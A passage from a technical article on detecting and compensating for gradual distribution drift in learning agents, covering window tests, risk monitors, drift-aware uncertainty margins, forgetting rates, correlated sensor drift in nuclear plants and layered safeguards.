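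Another remedy is to use windows of many lengths. Ten pairs, with lengths doubling from 1,000 to 512,000, would cover a wide range of drift rates. Dividing the permitted false alarms among ten tests raises z from 4 to about 4.5. The drift of 10⁻⁵ would then trigger the pair of 8,000-observation windows as soon as both were full, after 16,000 steps. Oda gets a similar range of memory lengths without storing all the data, by starting new tests at geometrically spaced times. These tests must also share the permitted false alarms.

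### References that absorb the change

Updating a fixed reference when it becomes outdated may absorb the change that the test should detect. Suppose the reference is an exponentially weighted average with an effective memory of 5,000 observations. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives the lag of such an average under steady drift as its effective memory minus one, times the drift per step. At a drift of 10⁻⁵ per step, the lag is 0.05. The average of the latest 1,000 observations lags by 0.005, so the gap between the two settles at 0.045. A test with z = 4 needs a gap of about 0.054, so the expected gap stays too small to trigger it.

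Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, compared fixed and updated references for detecting attacks on industrial control systems. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a reading during an attack looks more abnormal than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On data from a water treatment testbed, a detector called GDN had an AUC of 0.814 with a fixed reference. Refitting the reference every hour to a trailing 12-hour window lowered the AUC to 0.771, because the window included part of a ten-hour attack. Pausing the updates while alarms were elevated raised it to 0.802.

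Keeping the old reference also caused false alarms. On this testbed, four of the five detectors flagged about 80% of normal readings when their alarm thresholds were set on the training data. On a water distribution testbed, a guarded update raised GDN's AUC from 0.450 to 0.785. Across all 15 combinations of detector and dataset, the average AUC was 0.751 without updates and 0.759 with guarded updates everywhere. Updating only where typical readings had moved far from the reference raised the average to 0.809. But that policy used the whole recording to decide where to update, which a live system can't do, and it didn't transfer reliably to a set of short chemical-process recordings.

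A guard that relies on the alarm also lets through drift too slow to trigger it. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) describes a clinical monitor that updates its reference only when its test detects no drift. This keeps out abrupt changes, but slow drift becomes part of the reference, and the next comparison starts from the drifted value.

### A fixed limit on harm

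An agent can avoid much of this dilemma by fixing the level of performance it will accept instead of fixing what the data should look like. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed such a monitor for deployed models. Risk here means expected loss, such as the error rate of a classifier. The monitor works as follows:

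1. Compute an upper confidence bound on the risk from labeled data collected before deployment.
2. As labels arrive during deployment, update a lower confidence bound on the risk since deployment.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a tolerance.

The user can also replace the first bound with an absolute limit, such as an error rate of 20%. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, even if the distribution keeps drifting. In a test on distorted images of handwritten digits, only shifting the digits consistently triggered an alarm. The other distortions were visible but didn't raise the classifier's error rate enough to matter.

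Under drift, the guarantee concerns the average risk since monitoring began, which can hide a recent deterioration. Suppose an email filter has an error rate of 10% for 100,000 emails, after which the rate rises by 0.001 percentage points with each email. The current rate passes a limit of 20% after 10,000 more emails. The average since monitoring began doesn't pass that limit until about 56,000 emails after the drift began, when the current rate is 66%.

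Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe a version that starts a new test at every observation and raises an alarm when any of the tests does. With simple confidence bounds of four standard errors, this version would raise an alarm about 14,400 emails after the drift began, when the error rate was 24%. It needs more computation, and it guarantees only that the average run before a false alarm is long.

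The largest practical burden is obtaining correct labels. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reduce it by having another model label most of the data and using a few true labels to correct that model's bias. Suppose the labeling model's labels imply an error rate of 10% on a large batch. On a small sample that also has true labels, they imply 12%, but the real error rate is 16%. The corrected estimate for the batch is then 10 + (16 − 12) = 14%. The false-alarm guarantee holds no matter how poor the labeling model is, but the monitor still needs some true labels in every round.

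### When a small error is enough to cause disaster

In a regret bound, an error of 0.02 is a small loss, but near a safety limit it can be catastrophic. Suppose a tank may burst if its pressure exceeds a limit. An agent estimates from noisy readings how much pressure a pump produces, then chooses a setting that should keep the tank 0.015 below the limit. The pump's output drifts upward by 10⁻⁶ per step.

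With σ = 0.5 and z = 4, the test over all splits fires after 40,000 steps. The agent's estimate lags by half the movement, so the lag uses up the whole margin after 30,000 steps. The tank is then over its limit for the last 10,000 steps before the alarm, and although a restart corrects the estimate, it comes too late if the tank has already burst.

The remedy is to make the agent allow for drift that it hasn't detected. If the mean can move by at most c per step, the average of the last n observations can lag by cn/2. Adding this to the usual random error gives a radius of

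zσ/√n + cn/2.

The first term shrinks as data accumulate, but the second grows. Their sum is smallest at n = (zσ/c)^(2/3), where the radius is

1.5 (zσ)^(2/3) c^(1/3).

The agent's uncertainty interval should never be narrower than this width. Keeping more observations would only widen it. The table uses σ = 0.5 and z = 4.

| Fastest plausible drift per step | Observations worth keeping | Minimum radius |
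|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 740 | 0.111 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 3,420 | 0.051 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 15,900 | 0.024 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 73,700 | 0.011 |

For the pump, the agent should keep 15,900 readings and a margin of 0.024. That margin covers the lag and four standard errors of noise, whether or not a test fires. The drawback is a lower working pressure at all times, including long periods when the pump doesn't drift.

Google Cloud's *TrueTime and external consistency* describes a database that already handles time this way, representing the current time as an interval instead of a single value. The interval is wide enough to allow for network delay and possible clock drift since the last synchronization. If a clock could gain or lose up to 100 microseconds per second, its interval would need an extra 3 milliseconds on each side after 30 seconds.

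Wider intervals can make transactions wait longer, unless the uncertainty is shorter than a network exchange that the database needs anyway. The method depends on a known limit to clock drift, and the system monitors for violations. A learning agent seldom has a known limit on drift. It may have to estimate a plausible rate from past records, which can't rule out faster drift later.

### Forgetting without waiting for an alarm

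An agent that keeps only the latest 15,900 readings is using passive forgetting. Exponential forgetting involves the same balance between lag and noise. If the agent forgets a fraction ω of its accumulated information at each step, its mean squared error under steady drift is about

c²/ω² + σ²ω/2,

which is smallest at ω = (4c²/σ²)^(1/3). Singh (2026), in *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge*, derives a formula of the same form for regression with many features. For σ = 0.5 and a drift of 10⁻⁵, the best ω is 0.0012, which corresponds to a memory of about 850 observations and a typical error of 0.015.

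Overestimating the drift does less harm than underestimating it. If the true drift is 10⁻⁶, the setting for 10⁻⁵ gives an error of 0.012 instead of the best possible 0.007. If the true drift is 10⁻⁵, the setting for 10⁻⁶ gives 0.040 instead of 0.015.

Singh's method estimates the right forgetting rate, ω, while running, by comparing recent squared errors with their average over about 20,000 steps. Steady drift that lasts much longer than that also raises the average, which weakens the signal until the predictions get worse again.

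Passive forgetting also discards rare events that the agent may need. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) considers a predictor of extreme radio interference that uses separate estimates for different conditions. If a condition occurs 10% of the time and the predictor learns from the most extreme 5% of readings in it, a window of 1,000 observations contains only about five useful examples for that condition.

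### Changes that no test observes

None of these methods can detect a change in something the agent doesn't measure, such as the reward of an arm it no longer tries. Measurements can also be misleading when the instruments themselves drift.

Nuclear power plants often have several pressure sensors measuring the same quantity. Online monitoring compares each sensor with the group's average to find which ones need calibration. If one of four sensors drifts by 1%, it differs from the average by 0.75%. If all four drift by 1% together, the differences stay at zero, so this comparison never detects the drift.

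Regulators raised this problem in the *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Drift monitoring could identify 31 of the 35 failure modes under review, but the staff were concerned that it would miss drift shared by a whole group of sensors. The method therefore limits how long a group can operate before at least one sensor is calibrated. AMS Corporation (2021), which developed the method, reproduced the regulator's questions in its replies. Those questions mention a few cases in which manual calibration found unsafe drift that monitoring had missed.

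Scheduled re-tests work in the same way for a learning agent. The agent might try a rejected arm again, or check a classifier against newly verified labels. If a quantity can drift by at most 10⁻⁶ per step and the agent can tolerate an error of 0.01, the re-tests can be up to 10,000 steps apart. The drawback is the effort spent on re-tests that find nothing wrong. When the evidence is noisy, each re-test must include enough observations to reveal an error of 0.01.

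A scheduled restart limits how long old data can affect an estimate, even if the detector never fires. With a drift of 10⁻⁵ per step, restarting every 10,000 steps limits the lag to 0.05, but the agent would restart just as often in a stable environment. A restart can't correct a faulty sensor, because the new data contain the same error as the old.

### When drift is deliberate

The calculations so far also assume that nobody shapes the drift to avoid detection. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) proves that some drifting streams escape common window schemes. If an opponent may influence the data, an agent needs checks that don't rely on those windows, such as a fixed limit on losses and independent re-tests at unpredictable times. A minimum width based on natural drift rates gives less protection, since an opponent may cause faster drift. Independent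 checks require evidence that the opponent can't influence, which may be expensive or unavailable.

### Whether detection is enough

One view is that a good detector is sufficient because the changes it misses are small. The bounds for ADWIN and for significant shifts support this view. Shekhar and Ramdas also support it by showing that, for tests designed to detect only harmful changes, the expected detection delay falls as the increase in a model's loss grows. An agent can benefit from such a detector without knowing the drift rate. The view assumes that losses are recoverable and roughly proportional to the error, and that the detector has a long memory and observes everything relevant. It also assumes that the drift is slow enough for the undetected error to be tolerable.

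These assumptions are reasonable for a website choosing between advertisements. At a drift of 10⁻⁶ per observation, an agent with a good test has an average lag of about 0.01. A minimum radius of 0.024 might not help. If two advertisements differ by 0.02, the agent could never rule out the worse one, and showing both equally often would lose 0.01 per visitor, which may be as much as it would lose to the drift.

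The opposing view treats detection as a supplement to constant caution. It assumes that some losses are too large to accept even once, and that someone can put a credible limit on the drift rate. Suppose a wider safety margin adds a loss of 1 per step, or a million over a million steps. The margin is worth having if it removes a 1% chance of a loss greater than 100 million. A single error might cause a loss that large when controlling a pressure tank or treating a patient, but no single error on a website comes close.

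An agent with standing caution still benefits from a detector, because its assumed drift rate may be wrong. Suppose the pump agent allows for a drift of 10⁻⁶ per step, but the true drift is 10⁻⁵. With 15,900 readings and no test, its estimate would lag by 0.08, more than three times its margin of 0.024. A test over all splits of the retained readings would fire after about 8,600 steps, limiting the lag to 0.043. This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because the lag still exceeds the margin. The alarm also gives the operator a reason to raise the assumed drift rate, since restarting with the same margin would lead to the same problem.

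When the stakes are high, combining safeguards is therefore easier to justify than relying on one. The pump agent could keep its minimum margin for slow drift and its test for faster changes. It would also need scheduled calibration, because both safeguards rely on the pressure sensor. If the sensor can also drift by 10⁻⁶ per step and is calibrated every 10,000 steps, its drift between calibrations adds 0.01 to the required margin, for a total of 0.034.

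A last safeguard would be an automatic shutdown at a fixed pressure. U.S. nuclear rules, which the NRC's evaluation cites, require protective settings that correct an abnormal situation before it exceeds a safety limit. The shutdown needs its own calibrated sensor and enough margin to act in time, but it doesn't depend on the agent detecting a change.
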